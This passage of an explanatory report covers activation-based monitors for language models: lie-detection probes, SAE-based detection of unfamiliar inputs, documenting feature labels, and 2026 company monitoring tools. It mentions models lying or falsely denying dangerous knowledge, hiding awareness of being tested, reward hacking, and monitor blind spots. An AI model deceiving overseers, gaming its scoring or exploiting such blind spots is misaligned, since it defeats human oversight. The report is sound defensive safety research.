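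Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. It may also be that the probe never learned to detect lying. If it learned to flag confident, detailed claims, for example, it would flag a frank admission and miss a false "I don't know how to do that." The researchers accept that differences between their artificial training data and the test conversations probably contributed. One test would be to train the probe on false denials about harmless subjects. If it still worked backwards on dangerous knowledge, the safety pressure would be a more likely cause than the wording.

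The best kind of lie to train on also varied. In Mistral's later layer, fabrications worked best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure sets. For the gender secret, the original training data without any DolusChat examples did best. A mixture of all three kinds was never best. This is surprising, since varied evidence helped in choosing labels such as "code error". With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, though, a mixture contains only about a third as many of each kind, so a larger mixture might do better. The researchers suggest training a separate probe for each kind of situation, with another component choosing which to use. That component would have to recognise situations that none of the probes had been trained on.

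The contrast with the harmful-intent probe is partly due to how far the inputs shifted. Smith and colleagues changed the datasets and the way requests were disguised, but what counted as a harmful request stayed the same. Liars' Bench varied the model's reason for lying, the subject of the lie, and often the form of the answer. A claim that a monitor works on unfamiliar inputs means little without a description of how those inputs were unfamiliar.

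### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a monitor can't be made to work everywhere, it would help to know when it has left the territory where its developers tested it. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used SAEs for this purpose in image classifiers. They trained SAEs on several layers of two ImageNet classifiers and calculated the average feature activations for each class. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts a class c. At each layer, the method compares the image's feature activations z with the average μ_c for that class:

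similarity = (z · μ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

The method then averages the similarity over the layers and marks the image as unfamiliar if the average is below a threshold. An X-ray that the classifier labels a jellyfish, for instance, should share few active features with ordinary jellyfish images.

On eight sets of images from outside ImageNet's classes, the method had an average AUROC of 0.92 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.89 for the best of seven existing methods. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the difference was negligible (0.896 against 0.893). Results varied widely across the sets. When the researchers set the threshold for the transformer so that 95% of familiar images passed, the method misclassified only 3.5% of handwritten digits as familiar, but 84% of the images in SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's.

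A new jailbreak in ordinary English could resemble SSB-Hard more than handwritten digits. The threshold also marks 5% of familiar inputs as unfamiliar, which would give a busy chat service 50,000 unnecessary warnings per million familiar inputs. A developer could reduce the work by sampling the warnings to find new kinds of input, then testing the monitor on those.

Karmacharya and colleagues also checked directly whether feature labels fit unfamiliar images. GPT-5.5 wrote each label from ImageNet photographs that strongly activated the feature. The researchers then used three sets of 200 images: familiar images, images of new kinds of things, and altered or unusual images of familiar things. They took the most active features on each image and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's label fitted the image. Labels fitted familiar images better than either kind of unfamiliar image, especially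 in later layers.

This is good evidence that labels from top-activating images become less accurate under distribution shift, at least in an image classifier. The true drop may be larger, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to reject a label only if it was clearly wrong. The test covered only features that fired, so it measured false alarms but not misses.

The study did not apply the method to a language model. A chatbot doesn't sort its inputs into a thousand classes, so there is no obvious average to compare a request with. Developers could calculate an average for each kind of conversation in a monitor's test data, such as coding help or medical questions, and treat any request far from all of these averages as untested.

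### What to record with a label

A label in a public database is usually a short phrase with a score. For a monitor, it needs to come with a description of the evidence. Here is what a record might contain for the "medical emergency" feature from the first section, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the label | 80 passages from English news and forums, half of them top-activating and half from weaker activations |
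| Trigger test | Fires on 2 of 1,000 ordinary chat messages, but on 140 of 500 messages about crashing servers and other figurative emergencies |
| Measured misses | Stays off on 45 of 500 emergencies described in medical terms, and on 210 of 500 described in everyday words |
| Effect test | On 50 varied prompts, steering produces advice to call an ambulance in 31; a random feature at the same strength does so in 1 |
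| Contexts tested | English news, forums and chat; no other languages, no images |
| Versions | The exact model, SAE, layer and feature number, with the date of the tests |
| Alert threshold | 4.0, with the detection and false-alarm rates at that value |

The entry on misses is the hardest to fill in because someone has to collect examples of emergencies without looking at whether the feature fired. In this example, it is also the entry that would change a developer's mind, since a feature that misses 42% of emergencies described in everyday words is a poor basis for monitoring ordinary chat. The effect test matters less for a monitor, but someone will eventually want to steer with the feature, so the record should show whether the label covers that use.

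How often the feature fires is also worth recording, because average interpretability scores can hide a few messy features that fire very often. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting the scores by frequency. They also changed the training penalty to discourage features from firing on more than about 10% of tokens, which removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

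A developer can use the version entry to see when the rest of the record is out of date. If the SAE changes, the same feature number may refer to something else. In some experiments, Smith and colleagues randomly reset a share of the features before training the SAE further on chat data, so old labels for those features would be meaningless.

If the model changes but the SAE doesn't, the feature's label may still be accurate. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. But the feature could still activate more strongly, which would push more harmless requests over a fixed threshold. Rerunning the original tests would catch this if there are enough examples. A fall in detection from 90% to 50% would be obvious with 100 harmful requests. A rise in false alarms from 0.1%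 to 0.5% would be hard to see with 1,000 harmless requests, because the expected number would rise only from one to five. With 10,000 requests, it would rise from 10 to 50.

If a "malware" feature stops firing on malware questions after an update, the model may still be able to answer them. Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of them seemed to hide it instead. A developer could check by trying to recover the knowledge with different wording or a little more fine-tuning.

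### Monitors at AI companies in 2026

AI companies have several reasons to want monitors that use activations. The simplest way to oversee a model is to read its answers and written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that this will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

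The team used to aim mainly to fully explain how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, some months after its negative results on harmful requests.

Lindsey writes that as unwritten reasoning grows, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into text. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description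 alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

Each of these descriptions is about a single activation, so they avoid one of the main problems with labels, which is that a label has to fit every input on which its feature fires. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

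The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable text. A model that describes activations can also add information it learned elsewhere, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Such checks are practical in an audit of one model, but much harder for a monitor that must process millions of conversations.

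A monitor can also use a trained probe instead of the description. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in real time. The company reports a clear internal signal when this happens. The results with lies suggest training such a probe on some ways of cheating and testing whether it detects others.
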